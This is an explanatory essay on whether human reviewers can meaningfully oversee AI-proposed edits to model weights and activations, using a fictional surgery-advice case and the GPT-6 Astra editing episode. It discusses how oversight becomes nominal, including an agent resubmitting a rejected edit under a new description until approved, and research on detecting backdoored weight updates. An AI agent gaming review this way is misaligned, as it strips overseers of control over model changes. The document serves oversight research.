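# Whether human reviewers can meaningfully oversee proposed edits to neural network internals

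## Edits to a model's internals and what it means to review them

Model editing means changing a trained neural network directly, either by rewriting some of its stored numbers or by altering the signals that pass through it while it runs. Engineers use it to correct one behaviour without retraining the whole network. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can increasingly make such changes too. Some researchers propose that a human expert should approve each edit after seeing a prediction of what else it will change. Whether people can do this well is an open question.

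### Weights, activations and a running case

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the list with tables of stored numbers and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and outputs one with a high score. The stored numbers, called *weights*, stay the same from one user to the next, and an ordinary open model has billions of them. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*, which are new for every input.

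Developers design a training process that adjusts a network's weights, rather than writing the weights by hand, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as a patient's age, though they can be wrong about what it represents.

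The following fictional case adapts an illustration from *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026). A hospital uses a language model to advise on surgery. The model advises against operating on a 72-year-old patient who has strong vital signs and a localised condition on which surgeons would normally operate. A surgeon looks at more answers of this kind and concludes that the model gives too much weight to age. The *target effect* of an edit is the change in behaviour it is meant to produce. Here, the edited model should give age less weight when advising on surgery, but still some weight, because age affects surgical risk. Any other change in behaviour is a *side effect*. For example, if the edited model also stopped suggesting lower drug doses for frail old people, a surgeon thinking about operations might never look for that change.

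### The main kinds of edit

| Kind of edit | What changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Some of the stored weights, often in one layer or a few | Until someone reverses it | Restore the saved weights, or subtract the recorded change |
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | As long as the software keeps applying it | Stop applying it |
| Ablation | The activation of one component or feature, which goes to zero or to its average | As long as the software keeps applying it, or until someone reverses it if engineers build it into the weights | Switch the component back on, or restore the saved weights |
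| Concept erasure | The weights that carry a concept | Until someone reverses it | Restore the saved weights |
| Fine-tuning of chosen parts | A subset of the weights, or small added matrices, through further training | Until someone reverses it | Take off the added matrices, or restore the saved weights |

The best-known weight edits correct facts. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit find where a model seems to store a fact and rewrite the weights there. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from methods that leave the original weights alone and add a memory or extra parameters.

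Much of what a weight edit does is visible in its simplest form, the rank-one edit. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the edited table is

$$W' = W + \lambda\, u k^{\top}$$

where $u$ and $k$ are lists of numbers and $\lambda$ is a single number. When an activation $h$ arrives, the output of that table moves by $\lambda (k^{\top} h)\, u$. So $u$ fixes the direction of the push, $k$ fixes which inputs set it off, and $\lambda$ fixes how hard it pushes. In the surgery case, $k$ should respond to elderly patients whom the model is about to advise on an operation. If it also responds to every high-risk patient, whatever their age, the edit will act on them too.

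Steering changes a model's activations. Engineers collect activations on outputs that show some behaviour and on outputs that do not, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. The software adds a multiple of this direction at chosen layers each time the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats easy reversal as one of steering's main attractions and rates fine-tuning as hard to reverse. However, steering is imprecise because it usually pushes every token in the same way, whether or not the token is relevant to the behaviour.

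*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering direction into a set of permanent rank-one weight edits. The edits strengthen the components that already push in the wanted direction, weaken those that oppose it and leave most others unchanged. This is a different intervention from the original steering, so a hospital that had tried the steered model for a month would still have to test the permanent version.

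Ablation is a cruder edit that switches a component or feature off. In the surgery case, the model would no longer register age through that feature at all, which is more than the surgeon asked for. Engineers can also build ablation into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) describes finding the direction linked to a behaviour and projecting it out of every weight matrix that writes to the model's main internal stream. For a direction $r$ of length one, each matrix $W$ becomes $W - r r^{\top} W$. This removes the part of $W$ that lay along $r$, which nobody can recover from the edited matrix alone.

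Concept erasure has a similar aim, but it starts from a concept and removes it from the weights wherever the method finds it. Barez gives the example of PISCES, a method that might erase the link from age to risk while keeping the rest of what the model has learned about age.

The last kind of edit is ordinary training restricted to chosen parts of the model. Engineers freeze everything else and train on examples in which age should not decide the outcome. A common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains small extra matrices alongside the frozen weights. Engineers can remove these matrices as long as they have not been merged into the weights.

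The safe way to undo any lasting edit is to restore a saved copy of the old weights. This works cleanly for the latest edit, but undoing an older one this way also discards every edit made since. Without saved weights, undoing an edit is harder but not hopeless. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) showed that removing the strongest components of an edited matrix moves the model's outputs back towards the original. But this removes good edits along with bad ones. In a test by Jiang and colleagues on GPT2-XL, an older open model, wholesale removal preserved only 21% of the edits that should have stayed. Their own selective method preserved 74%, but it requires already knowing which edits to remove.

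A lasting change to the weights does not guarantee a lasting change in behaviour either. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering that researchers had built into the weights of five open models. After routine further training, the altered weights remained, but in some runs the old behaviour returned. The mechanism is unknown. A hospital that updates its model every few months could lose the correction and keep some of the side effects.

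### The workflow that Barez proposes

Barez's agenda sets out the fullest plan for putting an expert in charge of such edits. It uses three programs. The target model gives medical advice. An investigator model, a second language model, learns to read the target's activations and answer questions about them in plain words. An agent turns the expert's requests into technical operations. The system is designed so that the expert can speak to the agent in medical terms and never needs to understand neural networks.

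In the surgery case, the surgeon might ask why the model advised against operating. The agent would then propose competing explanations. Age may suppress the recommendation directly, activate a more general "risk" mechanism, draw on something learned from the training data about how elderly patients fare, or matter only in combination with symptoms and history. The agent would test these explanations, locate the components responsible, and report in clinical terms that age outweighed the patient's condition. The surgeon would object and ask for a correction.

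The agent then prepares several candidate edits and tests each on held-out cases. It measures how often each edit fixes the problem and how much it disturbs other abilities, related and unrelated. Calculating these side effects in advance is itself a hard problem. The agent picks the candidate with the best trade-off and presents it to the surgeon for approval, along with the predicted outcomes. Once the surgeon agrees, the agent changes the model permanently and checks again, testing whether age still weighs too heavily, whether general medical reasoning has got worse, and whether the old behaviour has returned by another route, such as the patient's date of birth.

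Barez wants the change to be permanent so that a correction helps every later patient, whereas an instruction typed into one conversation lasts only until that conversation ends. In the agenda, Barez also concedes the risk that permanent changes can compound.

The surgeon plays a small part. The agent narrows the possible edits to one before the surgeon sees anything, and the post-edit checks happen after the change has been made. The description of how the agent selects an edit mentions approval in only one line. The worked examples earlier in the agenda have no separate approval step, and the edit follows directly from the expert's request.

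Barez calls this "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system", and reports no trial of the full sequence. Several of the parts already exist, including the editing methods and programs that describe activations in words. Barez proposes testing whether experts catch planted errors. He also acknowledges that networks are redundant, so a behaviour may survive in a pathway that nobody found, and that two individually harmless corrections may combine into a new fault.

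### Reviewing an edit, an answer and a program

Doctors already check the answers of medical AI systems, and programmers check one another's code changes. Experience with either is a poor guide to reviewing edits to a model's internals, though the tasks are similar.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which someone recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. Approving an edit is systemic oversight. A surgeon who wrongly accepts one answer puts one patient at risk and can examine that patient, but wrongly accepting an edit changes the advice for every later patient. If the model advises on 10,000 patients a year and the edit makes one answer in a hundred worse, 100 patients a year get worse advice. The surgeon has met none of them,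 and the errors are all in the same direction. However, usually no patient is waiting on an edit, so a reviewer can spend a day on it and ask for more tests, which is seldom possible with a single answer.

When a programmer replaces one rule about age with another, a reviewer can read both versions and work out at least the local effects of the change. A reviewer can't read a weight edit this way. A rank-one edit to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common size, can change nearly 17 million numbers, each by a little, and no single number means "age" or "surgery".

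Researchers are trying to make such changes readable. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that weight changes are "not generally interpretable", and they trained an add-on that lets an altered model describe its own alteration. On models with a hidden habit that only a secret phrase would trigger, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, against 1.38 for a guess based on twenty ordinary questions. But an add-on trained for one type of change was essentially useless on another. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of the weight change. It caught 40 of 47 sabotaged updates to a small model but none of 48 made with LoRA, while a check that ran the models and took little compute caught 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48. *Imprint Reader* (2026) uses descriptions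 of weight changes to guide further interventions. For now, reviewers cannot rely on reading the edit itself, so they judge test results and an account of the edit that someone or something else has prepared.

### What makes review meaningful

A person can sit at an approval screen without overseeing anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, give the most useful account of what is missing in such cases in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing.

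The first condition is *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the decision. The surgeon needs to know which patients the edit will affect, what else it may change, and how certain these predictions are. The surgeon does not need perfect knowledge or an understanding of how neural networks work, provided they know enough to recognise a bad edit.

*Causal power* means that the person's decision makes a real difference. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button would also be a pseudo-option if the agent could resubmit the same edit under a new description until somebody clicked "approve".

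*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, including staying attentive. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A surgeon reviewing a fortieth proposal at the end of a night shift may have all the knowledge and authority required and still not use them.

The last condition is *fitting intentions*, which means the person has to want to reduce the risk. Bad faith is the extreme way to fail this condition, and a conflict of roles is a more ordinary one. Barez's workflow creates this conflict because the expert who asked for the edit also approves it. Who should review the edit instead is disputed.

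These conditions come from conceptual argument, not experiments, and are deliberately vague. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Later work still uses the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects them to the design of oversight jobs. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ask how an attacker could undermine each one, for example by threatening or bribing the overseer. They include correcting a model's parameters among the actions an overseer may take. When the conditions are applied to reviewing edits, the parameter change is instead what the overseer examines, and the relevant power is the power to stop it.

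Gaube and colleagues build on the same four conditions but judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe. Oversight can meet the conditions and still fail by this standard, because a well-informed, attentive reviewer can approve an edit whose damage no available test would have shown. The four conditions are still the better place to start for model edits, because an organisation can check them before anyone comes to harm.

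Where one of them fails badly, the likely result is *nominal review*, which takes place but does not change which edits go through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that, in oversight generally, approval becomes "largely formal" when the reviewer lacks evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the outcome. People seem to notice when this happens. In an experiment with a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the outcome than participants who had one. This finding does not show how well they would have judged.

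Nominal review, in which a person approves edits without evaluating them, is hard to detect from the records. A reviewer who approves 50 edits out of 50 may have studied each one and found it sound, or may have studied none of them. The log is the same in both cases until a harmful edit comes up for review.

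## Checking the explanation behind a proposed edit

Every model edit rests on a claim that some component of the network does a particular job. In the surgery case, suppose the agent reports that it has found a feature representing the patient's age, that this feature is strongly active when the model advises against operating on old people, and that switching it off will correct the advice. The surgeon can follow this explanation, but it could still be wrong, and then the edit would change something the surgeon never wanted to change.

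### A feature labelled "age"

Researchers usually label a feature by running many texts through the model, collecting the ones that activate it most, and looking for what they have in common. In hospital records, the top examples for this feature might all be notes on people in their seventies and eighties. But most of those people would also have heart failure, diabetes or failing kidneys, as old people in hospital often do. A feature for age and a feature for surgical risk in general would therefore produce nearly the same list, and an agent looking for age would probably label either one "age".

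To separate the two readings, the reviewer needs young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. The activations below are invented.

| Patient | If the feature tracks age | If it tracks surgical risk | Measured activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, no illnesses | Low | Low | 0.3 |
| Aged 35, with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease | Low | High | 3.8 |
| Aged 78, no illnesses | High | Fairly low | 1.1 |
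| Aged 78, with the same three illnesses | High | High | 4.6 |

Comparing all four patients shows that the label is wrong. Adding the three illnesses raises the activation by 3.5 at either age, while adding 43 years raises it by only 0.8. The feature mostly tracks risk, and a sound risk feature should respond slightly to age. Someone who compared only the healthy 35-year-old with the ill 78-year-old would see the activation rise from 0.3 to 4.6 and wrongly take the label as confirmed, because those two patients differ in both age and illness.

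Switching this feature off would remove 3.8 units from the 35-year-old with heart failure and only 1.1 from the healthy 78-year-old, who is the kind of patient the surgeon complained about. The edit would do little for the people it was meant to help, and the model might start recommending operations for young people who are too ill to survive them.

The four patients illustrate the logic, but a real test needs many cases of each type, in varied wording, because a feature might respond to "heart failure" but not to "reduced ejection fraction". A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, called absorption, among the known pitfalls. For example, a narrower feature for nursing-home residents might activate for some old patients in place of the "age" feature, although the model still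 represents that they are old.

Activations also show only what a feature responds to, and leave open what the model does with it. Engineers can examine that with *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output moves. If $F$ measures how strongly the model prefers "operate" to "do not operate", the score is

$$\Delta = F(\text{patched run}) - F(\text{original run})$$

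Here the engineers would run the model on the healthy 78-year-old, replace the feature's value of 1.1 with the healthy 35-year-old's 0.3, and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the excess weight on age probably affects the advice by another route, and this feature is the wrong target whatever its label. The result can depend on which patient the replacement value comes from, so Lan and colleagues advise repeating such tests with several sets of inputs.

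### Explanations that looked right

A tidy explanation can easily mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early Google language model by reading the sentences that most activated individual units. They often found a clear theme for a unit, but the same unit could show a different and equally clear theme when they used another collection of text. They concluded that this happened partly because each collection was narrow. A label that an agent derives from one hospital's notes could fail in the same way at another hospital.

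Interventions seemed to offer firmer ground, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can mislead too. Suppose a direction $a$ in the activations varies with the patient's age but has no effect on the output, while a separate direction $b$ would affect the output but normally stays constant. An engineer searching for "the age direction" might settle on their combination, $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If two patients differ by $d$ along $a$, patching along $v$ shifts the activation by

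$$\frac{d}{2}(a+b)$$

This moves $b$, which had been dormant, and the advice changes. The engineer concludes that the model was using $v$ to represent age, but in ordinary use no information about age reached the output that way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it would also cover intuitively good explanations, and that the practical examples were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the general charge against patching, but if training and evaluation can produce such artefacts, a reviewer still has to know how the proposer did both.

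*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested engineers' assumption that they should first locate a fact inside a model and then change the weights there. The researchers used a standard tracing method to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact, then edited the fact at different layers and recorded how well each edit worked. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. Makelov and colleagues later offered a mechanism for this, in which an edit can work by activating a dormant route that the model did not use to recall the fact. So if the edited surgery model now gives the 72-year-old sensible advice, the edit has worked on that patient, but the agent's explanation may still be false.

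More recent work casts doubt on the idea that a direction has a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering direction that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two directions that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third task. These directions came from a search designed to find them, so they do not show that ordinary features behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be well behaved, but sees no reason to treat directions found by other methods as more natural than these. For a reviewer, these results mean that a test of the "age" direction at one strength does not cover an edit that applies it at three times that strength or combines it with an earlier correction.

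### Descriptions in plain language

Newer tools replace one-word labels with whole sentences. The most ambitious is the *natural language autoencoder*, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model as a pair. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation, giving $\hat{h}(z)$. Training adjusts both to make the average error small:

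$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

The formula rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the text is true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "harbour" stood for old age, and score perfectly. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on another model's summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. After training on the summaries, the descriptions capture 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and full training raises that to between 60 and 80%. Even then, they miss at least a fifth of the variation. A false statement can also survive training if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. For example, a description of a sick old man might falsely say "The patient has a family history of stroke" and still bring the reconstructor close to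 the right activation.

To check whether the descriptions used a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse. They also ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose with training on all five, though in one case only from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also tested a description by intervening in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, its activations seemed to represent "rabbit" before it wrote the line. The researchers rewrote the description of those activations to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English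 questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

They also counted false claims, which occurred at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But these counts cover only claims about the input text. A surgeon can check "the patient is elderly" against the notes, but no one can look up "the model considers him too frail for surgery", which is the claim that the edit depends on.

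Even a true description may not help much. If the notes give the patient's age as 72, an activation may well contain "elderly" even if age did not change the advice. The rabbit experiment suggests a better use of the tool. Engineers could rewrite "elderly" as "middle-aged", steer along the difference, and see whether the model now recommends the operation. More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those by other means.

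Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice that something is wrong. One of his examples shows why this takes medical knowledge. A patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model gave too little weight to the flight, and so to jet lag, and the system offers to steer the model towards jet lag. A doctor ought to object, because breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. The explanation could be accurate about the features and still lead to an edit that pushes the model towards diagnosing a harmless condition, and an engineer would be less likely to catch that than a GP.

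### How GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model

In November 2026, outside researchers had an unusually good chance to examine an edit written by an AI. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients, the signals that drive ordinary training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this "natively" editing the weights, and predicted that language models would soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights.

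The small model had a specific fault. On 93% of the MATH-500 answers it repeated itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, set out what Astra did about it. In two of the model's 24 layers, Astra altered 64 columns of one weight matrix. If $W_J$ stands for those columns and $u$ for a direction of length one associated with repetition, the new columns are

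$$W_J' = W_J - 6\,u\,(u^{\top} W_J)$$

If the 6 were a 1, this edit would be an ordinary ablation, removing whatever these columns write along $u$. With the 6, columns that used to add an amount $s$ in the direction of looping now add $s - 6s = -5s$, so they push the model away from looping five times as strongly as they used to push it toward looping.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit is a special case of known steering methods. It pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They also retraced Astra's steps. The prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra read some of the small model's answers and confirmed that they looped, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and chose where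 to apply it. In their view, Astra had acted like a clever researcher following a standard procedure.

They then improved the edit by keeping Astra's direction and training the part that determines how strongly to apply it. They also found that Astra's invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real answers would have. Yang and colleagues' reproduction supports this finding, with Astra's edit reaching 51.7%, against 27.4% for an edit of the same form whose direction came from the model's own answers. The two edits also changed different columns, so the source of the direction may not explain the whole gap.

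The headline score could have improved because the edit made the model better at mathematics or because it made the model less likely to loop. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues left the weights alone and switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Accuracy rose from 7.6% to 48.6%, which is 93% of the gain they had reproduced with the edit. They then took the 426 problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts and tried eight changes to how it generates text. Of the edited model's correct answers on these problems, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model could also solve with at least one of those changes. On medical exam questions, the edit beat a simple change to the randomness of the output by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

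*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) cites another case from the original experiments, in which Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematical ability of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues had concluded that such editing could remove an obstacle but not supply a missing ability. The edit was still useful, raising the model's score on a test of following instructions from 21% to 62%. A single answer from the edited model was also right more often than one under the best alternative setting, by 3.1 to 9.3 points depending on the mathematics test.

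Much of the criticism was about the word "natively". In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) pointed out that Astra made this edit by writing Python programs, although other experiments in the Astra post did involve reading raw weights. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argued that a smart human researcher could have done all the tasks.

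Several people also got similar results by changing other weights. Barry used a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes training 140 well-chosen weights, which brought accuracy to 39%. A larger edit in the same work altered 139,750 weights, only 58 of which Astra had also changed. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, when given the task, achieved the same fix by changing different weights. A list of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to what an edit does, which fits what Hase and colleagues found about facts.

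This is fairly encouraging for human review. Within about two weeks, outsiders had worked out the form of an AI-written edit, found its main effect, corrected the public account of it, and improved the edit itself. But they had a small open model, a full log of the run, and an edit that fits on one line. They were also specialists, and there were many of them because the original claim had drawn so much attention, with one post about it viewed nearly ten million times. A hospital reviewing an edit to a much larger model would have one surgeon, perhaps an engineer, and an explanation from the agent that wrote the edit.

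### What to ask for before accepting the explanation

There is no agreed standard for this. Lan and colleagues, who include Barez, call for one, and give an example of what happens without it. Two peer-reviewed papers offered contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network, and it took a third paper to show that each was partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticisms of published findings at any time. They also want guidelines that grow out of this, and systems that trace each claim to the evidence beneath it. They warn against treating any such guidelines as proof of correctness. Until something like this exists, a reviewer could reasonably refuse to consider an edit without the following:

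- At least one rival explanation, with cases on which the two predict different results. The proposer should write down the predictions before measuring anything. For the surgery edit, these cases are the ill young patients and the healthy old ones.
- Results on randomly chosen cases, including the ones where the explanation failed. Examples that the agent picked are worth very little.
- An intervention showing that the component affects the advice, at the strength the edit will use and with earlier edits in place.
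- The same intervention with a random direction of equal size. If that changes the advice about as much, the explanation has added nothing.
- A comparison with the simplest alternative, such as an instruction in the prompt or a different setting. If that achieves nearly all of the gain, as it did on MATH-500, a permanent change to the weights needs some other justification.
- The exact change and a full log of how the proposer arrived at it, so that someone else can repeat the work.

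The surgeon can't run most of these checks, but is the best person to write the example patients for the first check. An engineer might not think of an 80-year-old who still runs marathons, or a 30-year-old whose heart couldn't withstand an anaesthetic. The agent should not choose these patients, because it would tend to draw them from the same records that led to the label "age".

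## Calculating side effects before an edit is made

Suppose the example patients confirm the agent's explanation, and the agent has found the component that makes the model advise against operating on old people. Editing that component could also change other advice, such as recommending the lower drug doses that frail old people need. Engineers can calculate part of an edit's effect in advance, and for the simplest edits the calculation fits on one line, but predicting how the edited model will behave is much harder.

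### Why edits spread

One component usually contributes to several behaviours. If a model uses the same age feature to advise on surgery, drug doses and cancer screening, an edit to that feature can change all three.

Concepts also overlap in the activations, because their directions are rarely at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures this overlap, with 0 for none and 1 for identical directions. If "old" and "frail" have a cosine of 0.5, pushing an activation 4 units along "old" also moves it 2 units along "frail".

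In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited an older model to say, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Two of the editing methods they compared also made the model say that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in medicine. Their own method, ROME, did not change Millikan's field, and its formula can be used to work out how far such an edit reaches.

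### How far a ROME edit reaches

ROME treats one table of weights, $W$, as a memory. A subject such as "Pierre Curie" arrives as a key $k$, which is a list of numbers, and the table returns the value $Wk$, from which later layers produce facts about Curie. To store a new fact, engineers take the subject's key $k_*$ and compute the value $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer. They then look for a new table that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible:

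$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Here $K$ holds the keys already in the memory and $V$ holds their values. The solution is a rank-one edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$, the second-moment matrix of the keys, records which of their numbers tend to be large together. Multiplying the edited table by the key $k$ of some other input gives the side effect:

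$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The bracketed term is the change intended for $k_*$, and the fraction in front of it is the share of that change that the other input receives.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. In this example, the first number represents age and the second illness, and engineers make the edit for a healthy old patient, whose key is $(1, 0)$. The table compares two versions of $C$. In the first, $C$ is the identity matrix, so age and illness are unrelated in the stored keys. In the second, $C$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so old age and illness tend to occur together.

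| Patient | Key | Share if age and illness are unrelated | Share if they tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and healthy | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Old and ill | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 12% |
| Young and ill | (0, 1) | 0% | −60% |

When age and illness occur together, $C^{-1}k_*$ is proportional to $(1, -0.6)$. The edit responds to age but subtracts for illness, so the old and ill patient's share falls to $0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.12$. The same subtraction moves the table's output in the opposite direction for the young and ill patient. ROME produces this effect because it minimises the total disturbance over all stored keys, and young, ill patients are rare among them, though a reviewer may care about those patients a great deal.

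Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, so their edits protect whatever is common in an encyclopaedia. A hospital would need to estimate $C$ again from clinical notes.

The shares are exact only at the output of the edited table. Later layers transform the change, so 12% of it could leave the advice for one patient the same but reverse it for another whose case was borderline. A subject's key also depends on the words before it, so ROME averages $k_*$ over 50 short random openings, and no single mention of the subject has a key that matches the average exactly.

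The same kind of calculation works for Sun and colleagues' method, which turns a steering direction $v$ into rank-one edits. They set the trigger for each component to $W^{\top}v$, so the edit's strength on an activation $h$ is proportional to $v^{\top}Wh$, the component's original output along $v$. Engineers can run old patient records through the unedited model and rank them by this value, largest first. If drug-dose questions rank near the top, the edit will affect them too.

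### How far a steering push reaches

Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to the activation $h$. Let $s$ be the score for some behaviour, in log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a small push,

$$s(h + \alpha v) \approx s(h) + \alpha\, v^{\top}\nabla s(h)$$

where $\nabla s$, the gradient, lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. The product $v^{\top}\nabla s$ is the slope of the score along $v$.

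Suppose $\alpha$ is 4 and the slope for "recommend the operation" is 0.5. The score rises by 2.0, which raises the chance of a recommendation from 50% to 88%. If an unrelated behaviour, ordering an unnecessary scan, has a slope of 0.1, its score rises by 0.4 and its chance rises from 2% to about 3%. With 10,000 patients a year, that means nearly 100 more unnecessary scans. The same 0.4 rise would take a behaviour from 50% to 60%, so a reviewer needs to know the starting rate as well as the slope.

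This estimate is linear, but the true score usually curves. If the slope changes at a rate $c$ along $v$, the estimate is off by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\alpha^2$. With $c = 0.05$, the error for the needless scan is 0.025 at $\alpha = 1$, a quarter of the estimated rise. At $\alpha = 4$ the error is 0.4, so the true rise is twice the estimate.

Estimates of an edit's side effects become less reliable as the edit passes through more layers. Each later layer contains units that respond only above a threshold and steps that rescale the whole activation, so a push at layer 10 of 40 can change the slopes that the estimate relied on. When engineers steer at several layers, adding the separate estimates also assumes that no push alters the effect of another. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small early change can grow.

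### Predicting which facts change together

Gradients can also help predict how changing a model's confidence in one fact will affect its confidence in another. If a small training step makes the model more confident of fact $x$, the effect on its confidence in fact $y$ is proportional to the dot product of the two facts' gradients. When the gradients point the same way, the model should become more confident of both facts.

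Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this into a measure called GradSim. It is the cosine between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities, which engineers compute before editing:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta} P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_{\theta} P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ is its answer and $\theta$ is all the model's weights. Qin and colleagues edited facts and tested whether the model's answers about related facts changed to match. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the model should also answer that he speaks Arabic. The correlation between GradSim and success on the related facts reached 0.85 in the best case, out of a maximum of 1.

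This ripple effect is wanted, though, and a reviewer worries more about unwanted ones. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same after the edit.

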